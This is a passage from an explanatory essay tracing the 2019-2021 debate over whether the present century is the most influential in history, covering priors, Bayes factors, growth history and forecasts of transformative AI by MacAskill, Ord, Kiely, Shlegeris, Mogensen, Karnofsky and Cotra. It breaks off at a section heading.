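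A follow-up comment showed that the argument from averaging priors is weakened because 2,000 centuries without the event are also evidence about which prior is right. Suppose you start with even odds between Laplace's rule and a rival on which such events happen about once every 100,000 centuries. Those 2,000 uneventful centuries were 98% likely under the rival but 0.05% likely under Laplace's rule, so the rival should end up with nearly 2,000 times as much weight. The averaged chance for the next century then drops to about one in 100,000.

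Ord accepted that this would "lessen or eliminate" the effect he had claimed. He had assumed that people would choose the weights after taking the uneventful past into account, and said that choosing them beforehand might be better.

The estimate falls less if the past is divided into blocks by number of lives. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 21 chance of 20 uneventful blocks, and the same averaging gives about 0.2% for the next century. But the block size is arbitrary. With smaller blocks, the rule still gives about 5% for the next century but a much lower chance of the whole uneventful past. The weight that Ord's prior deserves in the average therefore depends on the block size, and the 0.2% estimate is no more reliable than the estimate of one in 100,000.

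Another commenter suspected that Ord's prior made high influence likely only by making a short future likely. The prior resembles one used by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who assumed that we are equally likely to be at any point in humanity's total lifespan. On that assumption, there is a 50% chance that the number of people who live after us will be at most the number who have lived so far, about 100 billion. The chance that we are in the first millionth of all people is one in a million, so we remain very unlikely to have great influence over an enormous future.

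Ord replied that the size of such a future makes up for its improbability. Gott's assumption implies a 1 in 10 chance that the total number of people who ever live will be more than 10 times the number so far, a 1 in 100 chance that it will be more than 100 times, and so on. Each tenfold increase is ten times less likely than the one before, so each adds the same amount to the expected number of future people. There is no limit to the number of tenfold increases, so the expected number is infinite.

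The commenter compared this to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing bet has infinite expected winnings. Any upper limit on the number of people makes the sum finite, and Ord had warned that his result might be brittle. Even if the result holds, it is a reason to work on preventing extinction, but it doesn't raise the probability that we live at the hinge of a long history.

### Kiely's sum over possible lifespans

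William Kiely, who had spotted the mistake in MacAskill's use of an expected million centuries, also proposed a replacement. He ignored past centuries and asked how likely this century is to be more influential than any later one.

If civilisation ends this century, this century must be the most influential of those remaining. If it lasts two centuries, the chance is 1/2, and if it lasts three, the chance is 1/3. Kiely multiplies each of these chances by the probability of that lifespan and adds up the results.

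In his first model, civilisation has a 1% risk of extinction in each century and lasts for at most 1,000 centuries. The 1% chance that it ends in the first century adds 1% to the estimate. The chance that it ends in the second is 0.99%, and half of that, 0.495%, is added. The third century adds 0.327%, and the total over all centuries is about 4.65%. More than half of the total comes from futures of ten centuries or fewer, even though civilisation has less than a 10% chance of ending that soon.

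Kiely's second model has a 10% chance of extinction this century, followed by complete safety until civilisation ends in the 1,000th century. The chance that this is the most influential remaining century is then 10% from the short future plus 0.09% (90% divided by 1,000) from the long one, or 10.09%. Civilisation's expected lifespan in this model is about 900 centuries, so MacAskill's original method would give 0.11%, or 1.1% after his tenfold adjustment for the early centuries. Kiely thought both figures were obviously too low, because that chance can't be lower than the chance that this century is the last one.

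He also noted that the probabilities for all possible centuries have to add up to 1. MacAskill had given each century a one-in-a-million chance while allowing that there might be ten billion centuries, which would make the total 10,000.

MacAskill replied that he should have used the harmonic mean of the possible population sizes instead of the ordinary mean. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals, so small values count for much more. Kiely's sum is the same calculation as MacAskill's correction. In Kiely's second model, the ordinary mean lifespan is about 900 centuries, but the harmonic mean is 9.9 centuries, and its reciprocal is about 10.09%.

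MacAskill accepted the calculation, then narrowed the question to futures with very large populations, a change he later added to his post. If you assume in Kiely's second model that civilisation lasts all 1,000 centuries, the prior for this century is 0.1%, about a hundredth of Kiely's estimate.

Kiely thought that narrowing the question left out people who could have had a vast future and lost it. Humanity might soon face a challenge, such as handing control to a benevolent AI, and then either flourish for billions of years or die out. People who saved their money and failed the challenge would have lived in a world with a small population, even though they could have made it large. He is right that excluding such worlds leaves out some of the people whose choices mattered most.

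Kiely's own sum has the opposite fault, because it includes short futures that nobody could have prevented. A commenter pointed out that if civilisation is certain to end soon whatever anyone does, this century easily ranks first among those remaining, but extra resources achieve very little. Almost all of the 10.09% comes from the assumed 10% risk of extinction. How much of it should count depends on how much of that risk an altruist could remove, which Kiely's model does not include.

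### A mixture of simple priors

One commenter was uneasy with choosing a single prior and proposed averaging over many, weighting each by how simple it is. Influence might be equally likely to peak at any time, or it might rise steadily, fall steadily, or have a single peak or trough. Assuming a big future and knowing only how many people live in each generation, the commenter estimated about a 20% chance that the most influential moment was in the past and a 1% chance that it falls in the next ten centuries.

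The commenter then took into account that people can influence those who come after them but not those who came before. This favours early times, and it raised the probability for the past to more than 50% and for the next ten centuries to 2%. Divided equally, the 2% gives each century 0.2%, which is within MacAskill's range even though the method is quite different. But because nobody can send money to the past, the relevant figure for donors is the probability given that the hinge is still to come. If the past gets exactly 50%, that probability is 4% for the next ten centuries, or 0.4% for each.

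Ord liked the idea of mixing simple priors, but he thought an exponential decline with an arbitrary average was at least as simple as a uniform prior with an arbitrary end. A much later comment argued that total ignorance requires an exponential, since someone who knows nothing has no reason to treat the next ten days differently from ten days a century from now. The probability for this century still depends on the average wait. It is about one in 100,000 if the average is 100,000 centuries, and about 5% if the average is 20 centuries.

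Carl Shulman argued that far-off centuries must have a very small chance of being the time when the world settles permanently into extinction or lock-in. If the chance of this were 1 in 1,000 each year, it would almost certainly have happened within a million years. Shulman thought the chance should depend more on technology than on dates, rising as lasting lock-in becomes feasible and falling later because the event has probably happened already. MacAskill called this "a really important comment" and said he should have included these considerations among his arguments for the hinge hypothesis.

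Another commenter thought that if influence tends to fall over time, and this trend outweighs other variation, then the present is more influential than any later time, though not the most influential time ever. The commenter was fairly agnostic about whether influence does fall, but thought the chance was surely above one in 100,000 and arguably above 5%.

The highest number in the comments came from an argument about ethics. MacAskill had already said that this time is much more likely to be special if what matters is your own particular values, since they may not exist at any other time. A commenter imagined someone with 20% credence in such a view, and suggested they should have nearly 20% credence that now is a hinge period. This argument doesn't depend on evidence about technology, and it works equally well in any century, so it can't show that this one is unusual.

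### Ord's one in six

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120. This is an estimate of danger that includes his views on particular risks, and he didn't derive it by updating his 5% prior. It therefore shouldn't be read as his final estimate of whether this century is the most influential, even though it is above 10% and came soon after his exchange with MacAskill.

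An existential catastrophe could happen in a century that isn't the most influential one, and the most influential century might be one in which people prevent a catastrophe or lock in good values. Accepting both Ord's 1 in 6 and MacAskill's 0.1% to 1% requires believing that a century with an existential catastrophe has at most a 0.6% to 6% chance of being the most influential. This is much lower than the "decent chance" Ord had in mind.

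The 1 in 6 also can't simply replace the 10% in Kiely's second model, a substitution that would give 16.75%, because Kiely's calculation is about extinction. The 1 in 6 is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which may leave survivors who go on for many centuries with little hope of a good future.

In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He still found an explosion credible and wanted people to prepare both for AGI arriving next year and for it arriving after 2040. These views are about the speed of AI progress and don't give a new figure for existential risk.

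The 2019 figures below come from *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* and the comments on it. A "decisive event" is a one-off event such as extinction or permanent lock-in.

| Date | Author | Exact claim | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacAskill | This century is the most influential ever | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 2019 | MacAskill, replying to Ord | A given person is among the 100,000 most influential ever | 1 in a million | None given |
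| 2019 | Ord, counting centuries | A decisive event first happens in the next century | 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000 | None given |
| 2019 | Ord, counting lives | The same, presented as a prior for the hinge hypothesis | 5% or 2.5% | Above 10% |
| 2019 | A commenter, counting years lived | The same | About 14% or 7% | None given |
| 2019 | Kiely, 1% extinction risk per century | This century is more influential than any later one | 4.65% | None given |
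| 2019 | Kiely, 10% extinction risk this century, then safety until the 1,000th | This century is more influential than any later one | 10.09% | None given |
| 2019 | A commenter, mixing simple priors | The most influential time falls in the next ten centuries, given a big future | 1% | 2%, after allowing for the direction of causation |
| 2020 | Ord, in *The Precipice* | An existential catastrophe happens by 2120 | None given | 1 in 6 |

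## 2020 to 2022: is it our influence that is surprising, or our early position?

MacAskill turned his 2019 post into a chapter for *Ethics and Existence*, a book of essays on Parfit's legacy. He released it as a working paper in September 2020, and Oxford University Press published the book in 2022. In both the working paper and the chapter, he concludes that the hinge claim is "quite unlikely to be true". He dropped the post's range of 0.1% to 1% and didn't replace it.

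If humanity has a long future, people today are already unusual in living before almost everyone else. The replies to MacAskill from these years are mostly about whether great influence would be a second coincidence, or roughly what you'd expect of people who live so early.

### A million people out of a trillion trillion

The chapter claims that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. MacAskill suggests reading "among the most influential" as in the top million, and he thought Parfit would have given the claim a probability above 10%. Parfit seems to have believed that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, people alive now are among the most influential ever, and it is hard to be almost certain that civilisation won't survive.

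The prior comes from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. MacAskill uses a version by the philosopher Teru Thomas: "A rational agent's priors locate him uniformly at random within each possible world." This means that before you learn anything about yourself, you should think you are equally likely to be anyone in the world. If m out of n people have some property, your prior for having it is m/n. The UK has 66.4 million people, so your prior for being one of its thousand strongest is about one in 66,000.

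To find n, MacAskill estimates how many people are still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. At a billion people per century, far fewer than now, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settles 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total is a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

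Even from a prior of one in a hundred million, reaching 10% takes a Bayes factor of about ten million, compared with 10,000 in 2019. MacAskill left the post's estimate of a factor of 100 out of the chapter, along with the argument about simulations. That factor would raise the prior only to one in a million. Raising it from one in a hundred million to 0.1%, the bottom of his old range, would take a factor of 100,000.

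General facts about the present can supply factors that large. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument for the hinge is that growth is unusually fast and can't stay that way. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times its present output for every atom in the galaxy, so the period of fast growth has to be short. He adds that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time has unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

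Suppose that a trillion people live during those 10,000 years, and that there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people are all among them. Your chance of being one of that million is then 10% of one in a million, or one in ten million. This is true whether a hundred trillion or a trillion trillion people are still to come. In the larger future, the well-established fact that you live during those 10,000 years multiplies your chance by a hundred billion.

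MacAskill's comparison with randomised trials is therefore misleading. A Bayes factor of ten million would be extraordinary in medicine, but it is easy to get from facts about when we live, because hardly anyone lives this early if the future is vast. However, these facts aren't evidence that we are more influential than people a few centuries from now, and this is the stronger part of MacAskill's case. He thinks the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but sees little reason to think we are those people.

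Donors only need to compare the present with the next few centuries, because nobody can count on passing money on for much more than 1,000 years. MacAskill accepts this and considers a restricted claim, that we are among the most influential of the people who will live in the next 1,000 years. He finds it much more plausible than the unrestricted claim, but still unlikely.

*Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a commentary on the chapter, includes a prior for a similar claim. If the next 1,000 years contain one 20-year period when altruists should spend instead of save, the chance that we're in it is one in 50. Raising that to 10% takes a Bayes factor of only about 5, so ordinary evidence about the present could settle the question. This prior is so much higher partly because it only requires living in the right period, not being one of the most influential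 people in it.

### Smaller populations and earlier events

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Shulman gave two reasons to expect influence per unit of resources to be highest early in history. Populations are smaller, so each person has a larger share of the world's resources. Earlier events can pre-empt later ones, since extinction or a permanent lock-in of values leaves nothing for anyone to decide afterward. He added that influence at an early time also requires some opportunity for lasting change and people who care about the distant future.

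The two reasons multiply. If the population is ten times as large in 1,000 years, and each year until then has a 0.1% chance of a decisive event, there is a 37% chance that the future will still be undecided by then, and each person's share of resources will be a tenth of what it is now. An opportunity as good as one of ours would then be worth 0.37 × 0.1, or about 1/27, as much. People living then would have to use their resources about 27 times better to have the same influence.

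A commenter pointed out that a small population isn't enough by itself to make each person influential. If every generation were a tenth as large, each person would have ten times the share of resources but only a tenth as many future people to affect. The population has to be small relative to the number of people still to come.

Both reasons favour 1960 over today. About 3 billion people were alive then, compared with nearly 8 billion in 2019, and the Cuban missile crisis and most of the Cold War were still ahead. But the smaller population multiplies each person's influence by only about 2.6. Shulman's case for 1960 depends more on how few people were working on the dangers, which made each additional person more valuable.

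The same reasoning could favor a much earlier time. Another commenter suggested that the most influential people might have lived when humanity was down to a few thousand, if it ever was, because any one of them might have determined whether humanity survived. But the commenter added that these people would probably have hunted bison in the same way whether or not they cared about the distant future.

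In his chapter, MacAskill replied to the case for recent decades. He now accepted that people could have known about dangers from new technology in 1970 or even 1920, but argued that they could have done little about AI or synthetic biology. Scientists did not develop the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and researchers had only recently learned from the success of deep learning what technical AI safety work should look like. He also doubted that anyone before Parfit's work on population ethics would have reliably made preventing extinction their top priority.

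MacAskill made a similar point about smallpox eradication, which Shulman had used as an example of how much early work can achieve. Eradication did an enormous amount of good for its cost, but MacAskill didn't think donors could have known this in advance, given how much foreign aid had failed. This is a fair point about choosing global health projects, but a weaker reply about biological weapons. Shulman thought better arms control was possible there, and nobody needed deep learning or population ethics to work on it.

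MacAskill discussed pre-emption only in a footnote to the chapter, where he explained that Trammell's model includes the risk of extinction or lock-in in the discount rate, not in influence. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* calls this "pretty weird", since the model hardly appears in the rest of the chapter. In the example above, the later opportunity is worth a tenth as much as ours if you compare influence alone, but 1/27 as much once you include the discount, so a donor who forgets the discount will be too willing to save.

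MacAskill had also argued in the comments that patient altruists might be saving for a world rebuilding from a few million people, when a little money would do a lot of good. Shulman replied that such a catastrophe would probably destroy their savings too. He thought the better reason to save was that other large donors might stop giving.

Shulman didn't estimate the probability of the hinge hypothesis. He gave reasons to think it less likely that this century is the most influential ever, but more likely that no later century will be as influential.

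### The surprise of living early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, published a reply to the 2019 post in November 2020. He agreed that the available evidence couldn't overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, so he disputed the prior.

Shlegeris began by working out what the post implied about extinction. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion centuries, as MacAskill had assumed, and every century is equally dangerous, the risk of extinction in each can be only about 0.00000009%. Shlegeris recalled that MacAskill had put existential risk over the next century at less than 1%, and guessed that he meant something like 0.1%, which is about a million times higher than those assumptions allow.

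Treating our century as an exception doesn't help much. Suppose only one century in a million carries any risk. If the chance of surviving all 10,000 of these risky centuries is 0.01%, the risk in each is about 0.09% (Shlegeris wrote 0.07%). So if you think the risk this century is 0.1%, you already think it is roughly a one-in-a-million exception. Shlegeris couldn't see why the evidence should be strong enough to show that but no stronger.

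He would reason the other way, because we know more about present dangers than about how long humanity will last. If nuclear weapons alone carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and this century is typical, then humanity probably won't last much more than 1,000 centuries.

Shlegeris later noted that this objection doesn't apply to MacAskill's revised text. MacAskill now assumes a vast future when he sets the prior, so the prior implies nothing about how likely extinction is. Shlegeris thought his other objections still applied.

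1. If humanity has a long future, a person chosen at random almost certainly doesn't live at an influential time.
2. It is reasonable to expect some early times to be influential.
3. We seem to live early, at a time when the risk of extinction isn't negligible.

These premises are hard to reconcile, and MacAskill resolves this by doubting premise 2. Shlegeris thought the strange part was premise 3, specifically that we live so early. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. He estimates that roughly a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now. Anyone who believes we are that early has therefore already accepted nearly all of the improbability, because living in the most influential century would be only ten times as surprising.

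He argued for premise 2 by asking what we would expect an early time to be like if we didn't know we lived in one. Early humans were few, and a volcanic eruption could have killed them all. If their descendants settle the universe, most will live in places that can never affect one another again, so no single disaster could reach everyone. Between these two periods, people may invent technologies that can destroy the world before they invent ones that make it safe.

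Shlegeris seems right that our early position is more surprising than our influence. Before you know when in history you live, the self-sampling assumption gives your chance of being influential. Once you know that you live early, you need the chance that an early person is influential, which the assumption doesn't provide. MacAskill agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he wants to count this as evidence instead of building it into the prior. The posterior is the same either way, provided you count it once and give it the same strength.

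Shlegeris gave no probability for the hinge hypothesis. His factor of ten would make it about 10% likely if you were sure that the most influential time fell within the lives of the first 100 billion people, and each of them was equally likely to be living at it. If you thought there was a 30% chance that the time fell within those lives, the figure for people alive now would be 3%. Both figures are far higher than one in a hundred million, but they are for living at the most influential time, which is easier than being in the top million.

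Shlegeris thought that because being early is so unlikely, we have reason to doubt that we really are. On his view, either humanity's future is short, we live in a simulation, or we are badly confused about something.

The inference to a short future is a version of the doomsday argument. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. You would have a 50% chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total were 200 billion, but only a 0.05% chance if it were 200 trillion. Learning that you are among them therefore makes the smaller total 1,000 times as likely as the larger.

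But MacAskill also accepts the self-indication assumption, which says that a world with more people is proportionally more likely to contain you. The larger world has 1,000 times as many people, so the two effects cancel exactly. He therefore can't use a short future to explain why we live early, and he still has to say how much influence early people in a long future are likely to have.

Shlegeris's next objection was that the same argument counts against investing for the future. If money can grow for centuries, people who start saving early can do far more good than people who start late. That would give us an opportunity almost nobody else in history has, and under MacAskill's prior we should distrust that kind of conclusion. MacAskill doesn't strictly contradict himself, because his definition of influence excludes investment. But if we should be suspicious of the claim that we can do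 far more good than other people, it shouldn't matter whether we would do it by spending or by saving.

### What later people will know

A reader of Shlegeris's reply wasn't persuaded that a prior should fall over time, because there are also good reasons to expect later people to have more influence, such as their greater knowledge. In the example of a population that grows tenfold over 1,000 years, later people would need to be 27 times better at using resources, and they might be, based on MacAskill's argument from the growth of knowledge.

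MacAskill makes this argument at greater length in the chapter. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that werewolves lived in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice. They also accepted slavery and thought torture was normal. MacAskill considers moral progress since then even more important than scientific progress. We still have large gaps in our knowledge, such as how big a disaster civilisation could recover from and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous amount of value.

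This doesn't mean that altruists should save forever. MacAskill expects learning to slow down eventually, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to improve. His argument also depends on whether morality really progresses. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* raises the possibility that moral views merely change with fashion, and that recent societies seem better to us because they think more like we do. If so, we can't assume that later people will spend our money on anything we would value.

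Shlegeris accepted that influence may still be rising, and suspected that the year someone builds the first superintelligence will be more influential than 2020. But he thought the rise couldn't go on for long. If influence rises because the risk of extinction rises, then either humanity dies out or the risk falls to almost nothing, and influence falls with it. He therefore doubted that the current decade was the most influential but found it plausible that the current century was.

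He also thought AI safety researchers would do more useful work closer to the arrival of human-level AI, when they would understand the problem better. That is a reason to build up the field for a few decades, but not to save for thousands of years without a particular plan.

### Mogensen on what the claim means

In his reply, written for the journal *Analysis*, Mogensen objected that "influential" is ambiguous, that the low prior depends on an odd version of the claim, and that the inductive argument doesn't show that we should save.

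A merchant in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future could, by our beliefs, have done great good by paying for trials of inoculation against smallpox. By her own beliefs, the best use of her money might have been to pay priests to pray for the dead. She is highly influential if we judge her by what she could have done. Mogensen's fix is to use our beliefs to judge the choice she would have made based on hers. She then has little influence, as the inductive argument requires.

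If she could endow a school to teach religious toleration, she might be very influential after all, but only if endowing it counts as direct work rather than investment. Mogensen found no principle in the chapter that settles such cases.

He also found it unclear whether "influence" means how much good direct spending can do, or how much more good it can do than investing. Suppose the merchant could do 1 unit of good by either spending or investing, while we can do 100 by either. The value of direct spending would have risen a hundredfold, but neither she nor we would have a reason to prefer investing. MacAskill seems to measure only the value of spending. If so, even a clear upward trend doesn't show that donors should invest, because the value of investing may have risen just as fast.

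Mogensen's objection to the prior starts from a strange consequence of MacAskill's claim. Under that claim, an astronomical number of people will live, so if we knew it was true, we would know that humanity wasn't about to die out. Working to prevent extinction this century would then not be urgent, which is the opposite of what Parfit meant.

Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. The prior then has to be an average over possible populations, as in Kiely's sum over lifespans. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, one in 7,700 of its members is among the million most influential people from now on. Multiplying by the 10% chance gives a prior of one in 77,000, and longer futures add almost nothing to it if they contain a trillion trillion people. As Mogensen notes, that prior is 13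 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

This prior is still low, and raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of about 8,500. Much of the remaining improbability doesn't depend on when we live. Even if this generation were certainly the last, a randomly chosen person would have only a one in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people. Some of the missing evidence is easy to find, since a rich donor who knows about the main dangers isn't a randomly chosen person. But nearly all of the increase in the prior comes from the chance that we are the last generation, so the correction does little to raise the probability that we have unusual influence over a long future.

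MacAskill could try to lower the prior again by counting people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the chance of being among the million most influential people of all time is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen replies that donors can't send money to the past, and that MacAskill himself believes we are more influential than anyone before us.

That belief is also a problem for the inductive argument. The self-sampling assumption gives a low prior to our being the most influential people so far, as well as to our being the most influential ever. If influence had risen steadily throughout history, every generation would have been the most influential up to its time, so it would be unsurprising if ours were too. But MacAskill mostly compares the past with today. He gives little evidence that people in 1600, like the merchant, had more influence than people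 in 1300, so he hasn't established a long trend that we should expect to continue.

Mogensen's correction raises the prior by a factor of about 13 trillion if extinction is as likely as in his example. His objections to the inductive argument remove a reason for lowering the estimate but don't raise it further. He gives no posterior and doesn't argue that the hinge hypothesis is probable.

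## 2021: forecasts of transformative AI become the main argument

The arguments so far are about how likely an early century is to be special, and none of them depends on when advanced AI will arrive. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a case that depends on dated forecasts of AI. A comment on MacAskill's 2019 post had already predicted another economic revolution from past growth, but it did not say what would cause it.

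### Measuring history by growth

The comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* started from output. This could be measured by the energy people harness, the number of people they can feed or, in modern times, gross domestic product, since all of these have risen roughly together. Over human history, output has grown by a factor of ten million to a hundred million, and its growth rate has risen by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. The commenter thought it pretty likely that growth would speed up tenfold again at some point, because it had done so three or four times before and faster growth seemed possible.

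If output grew 23% a year, about ten times a normal modern rate, it would multiply by a billion in 100 years, so there could be more growth in a single century than in all of history before it.

The commenter also gave a more cautious version, in which growth is steady except during rare revolutions. There have been two, the agricultural and the industrial, and each made growth more than ten times faster. Output grew roughly a hundredfold between the first and the second. At a little over 2% a year, output will grow about tenfold in the next century, and the commenter put the chance of another revolution in that time at "certainly >10%".

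The comment doesn't derive that figure, but it is easy to check. Suppose revolutions come at random, on average once per hundredfold growth. A tenfold increase is half of that on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of at least one revolution during it is 39%. Two examples are too few to settle the average, but for the chance to be below 10%, revolutions would have to average less than one per nine and a half orders of magnitude, and humanity has had two in seven or eight.

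This estimate is an outside view because it uses only the historical record and no theory of AI. MacAskill had used the term for the opposite conclusion. *Homo sapiens* has had two revolutions in 2,000 centuries, or one per 1,000 centuries, so counting by time suggests that the next century will probably be uneventful. The commenter replied that this reasoning has a very bad record over periods long enough for a lot of growth, and that calling it "the outside view" was a mistake. Both figures are base rates, but they differ because one counts years and the other counts growth. Ord's estimate rose for a similar reason when he counted lives instead of centuries. Growth seems the better measure here because economic and technological milestones have come more often when growth was fast.

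Another commenter made the related point that someone applying the principle behind MacAskill's prior long ago would have thought it extremely unlikely that life would reach the Moon in humanity's first million years, or that the first 10,000 years of farming would lead to the modern world. MacAskill answered that such events count against his prior only if they are important compared with what is still to come, and he was questioning whether they are. This is a good defence of a prior about the *most* influential time, but it doesn't rebut a forecast that something very large will happen soon.

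But to get from the forecast of "more than 10%" to a probability for the hinge hypothesis, you also need a reason to think the next revolution will be the last one that matters. The agricultural revolution transformed human life without permanently fixing anyone's values, and a third revolution might not fix them either.

### How good is the record?

In a more ambitious form of the growth argument, growth has been accelerating smoothly for thousands of years. Ben Garfinkel examined this idea, which he called the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Under this hypothesis, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the 20th century.

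Growth of this kind accelerates much more than ordinary compound growth. If an economy takes 1,000 years to double in size, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes 500 years, then 250, then 125. Any number of these doublings fits within 2,000 years, so output becomes infinite at a definite date. On the trend that the economist Michael Kremer described in 1993, that date falls early in the 21st century.

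Garfinkel found very little support for the hypothesis. Growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thought this could just as well have been a one-off change as the continuation of an old trend. Most of the earlier data are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-founded datasets were, if anything, slightly in tension with the hypothesis.

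A commenter on his post agreed that the figures for the year 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, because a 1.5-fold error in the population for the year 1 is enough to change the conclusion. The commenter still preferred smooth acceleration, because the rival account, with two sudden jumps between periods of steady growth, needs more adjustable parameters to fit the same data and fits badly after 1500, where the data are best. But the commenter admitted that smooth acceleration does not easily explain the stagnation of growth in recent decades. Someone else gave less weight to the number of parameters, and found the specific stories about sudden shifts more convincing than vague ones about knowledge and capital building up.

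Garfinkel's result weakens the dramatic forecast more than the modest one. If the hyperbolic trend isn't real, nobody can extend it to a date this century. The "more than 10%" estimate in the 2019 comment came from the version with sudden jumps, which is roughly the picture Garfinkel thought at least as plausible. But that estimate rests on two events, or only one if the data for early farming societies are too poor to use.

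### Karnofsky's chain of claims

Karnofsky had spent his career looking for ways to do as much good as possible with money, first at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He published the roadmap for his series on 30 June 2021 and summarized the series in *The "most important century" blog post series* on 24 September. He claimed little originality and credited much of the thinking to colleagues at Open Philanthropy and to others such as Shulman and Christiano.

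The series begins with the distant future. Karnofsky thinks that if technology keeps advancing, it could eventually support a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for a very long time. His main example is digital people, conscious beings made of software who could be copied, run at different speeds or reset. Their world might be free of disease and poverty, or a few people might hold absolute power over everyone else.

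Many people would accept that something like this could happen in 10,000 years. Karnofsky then claims that it could happen much sooner, because of a feedback loop that he thinks drove the economy for most of history. More resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources.

His diagram of the loop starts with eight units of food and eight ideas, and each idea multiplies the food supply by 1.5. That gives 205 units, enough for 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when people began to use extra resources to live better instead of having more children. In the diagram, the same small group now has 205 units of food but still has ideas at the old pace.

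The right kind of AI would restore the loop, because extra resources could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky calls this kind of AI PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work of speeding up science and technology. Standard growth models imply that if innovation were fully automated, productivity would go to infinity this century. Nobody expects that literally, but it suggests that very little time might separate PASTA from the galaxy-wide future. If the systems had aims of their own, things could go wrong just as fast.

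The remaining claims are that PASTA will probably arrive this century, that the idea sounds wild but we live in a wild time, and that people alive now could affect how it goes but aren't ready to. Most of the quantitative work is about whether PASTA will arrive this century.

### Where the dates came from

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a new and qualitatively different future. He has in mind PASTA, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress.

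He compares these figures with those in a report by Open Philanthropy that deliberately leaves out almost everything about how AI works. The report's estimates are meant to be reasonable for someone who went into isolation when people began trying to build AI, and who has since heard only how long they have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded. They give the probability that people will succeed by a given year. The method extends Laplace's rule, which Ord used for lock-in.

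| By | Karnofsky, transformative AI | Open Philanthropy, AGI: best guess | Open Philanthropy, AGI: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | More than 10% | 8% | 1% to 18% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 13% | 3% to 25% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 20% | 5% to 35% |

The report normally starts counting years of failure in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. With 65 such years by 2021, the plain form of Laplace's rule would give a 54% chance of success by 2100, so the report's 20% is cautious by comparison. Karnofsky notes that the start date matters less than you'd expect. Even if humanity has in some sense been trying for 10,000 years, the coming decades will contain a large share of all the research time and computing power ever devoted to AI.

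Raising a probability from 20% to two-thirds takes a Bayes factor of 8, compared with the 10,000 required under MacAskill's prior. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because transformative AI might arrive without AGI.

For evidence about AI itself, Karnofsky relied most on the 2020 biological anchors report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used the brain and evolution as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then estimated when someone could afford that much.

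Cotra first estimated how much computing a human-level system would do once trained. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she combined an estimate for the human brain with comparisons between existing AI systems and animals. She judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program had about as much computing capacity as a honeybee and was about as impressive. The reviewer questioned which abilities were being compared. The report then multiplied the estimate by ten to allow for AI being less efficient than nature, giving 10^16 operations per second.

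Training takes far more than that, and nobody knew how much more. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 32, so a machine running at 10^16 operations per second for that long would perform about 10^25 operations. That might be roughly enough if AI could learn as efficiently as a child. At the other extreme, training might have to repeat the work of evolution, which would take as many operations as all animal brains in history have performed. Estimates for training human-brain-sized models on long and difficult tasks fall between these extremes.

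The last step turned operations into years. As an invented example, suppose the largest affordable training run in 2020 was 10^24 operations, and that cheaper chips and bigger budgets multiply this by ten every five years. A transformative model would then become affordable in 2035 if it needs 10^27 operations, in 2050 if it needs 10^30, and in 2080 if it needs 10^36. If these three requirements are equally likely, the median date is 2050. Most of the uncertainty comes from the training requirement, and changing the probabilities can shift the forecast by decades.

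When Karnofsky was writing, no AI model was even 1% as big as a human brain, measured by the computations it performed. By the end of the century, on the report's assumptions, even the evolutionary amount might be affordable. That is why the method gave transformative AI good odds by 2100 without giving it very good odds by 2036. Cotra's own median date was about 2050 in 2020, and two years later she moved it forward to about 2040. (Forecasts have become shorter still since then.)

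Karnofsky said that the method's predictions agreed with the latest survey of AI researchers, who thought something like PASTA more likely than not this century. He also said that AI forecasting had no established field of experts, and that no expert consensus supported or contradicted his claims.

### What he put at 15% to 30%

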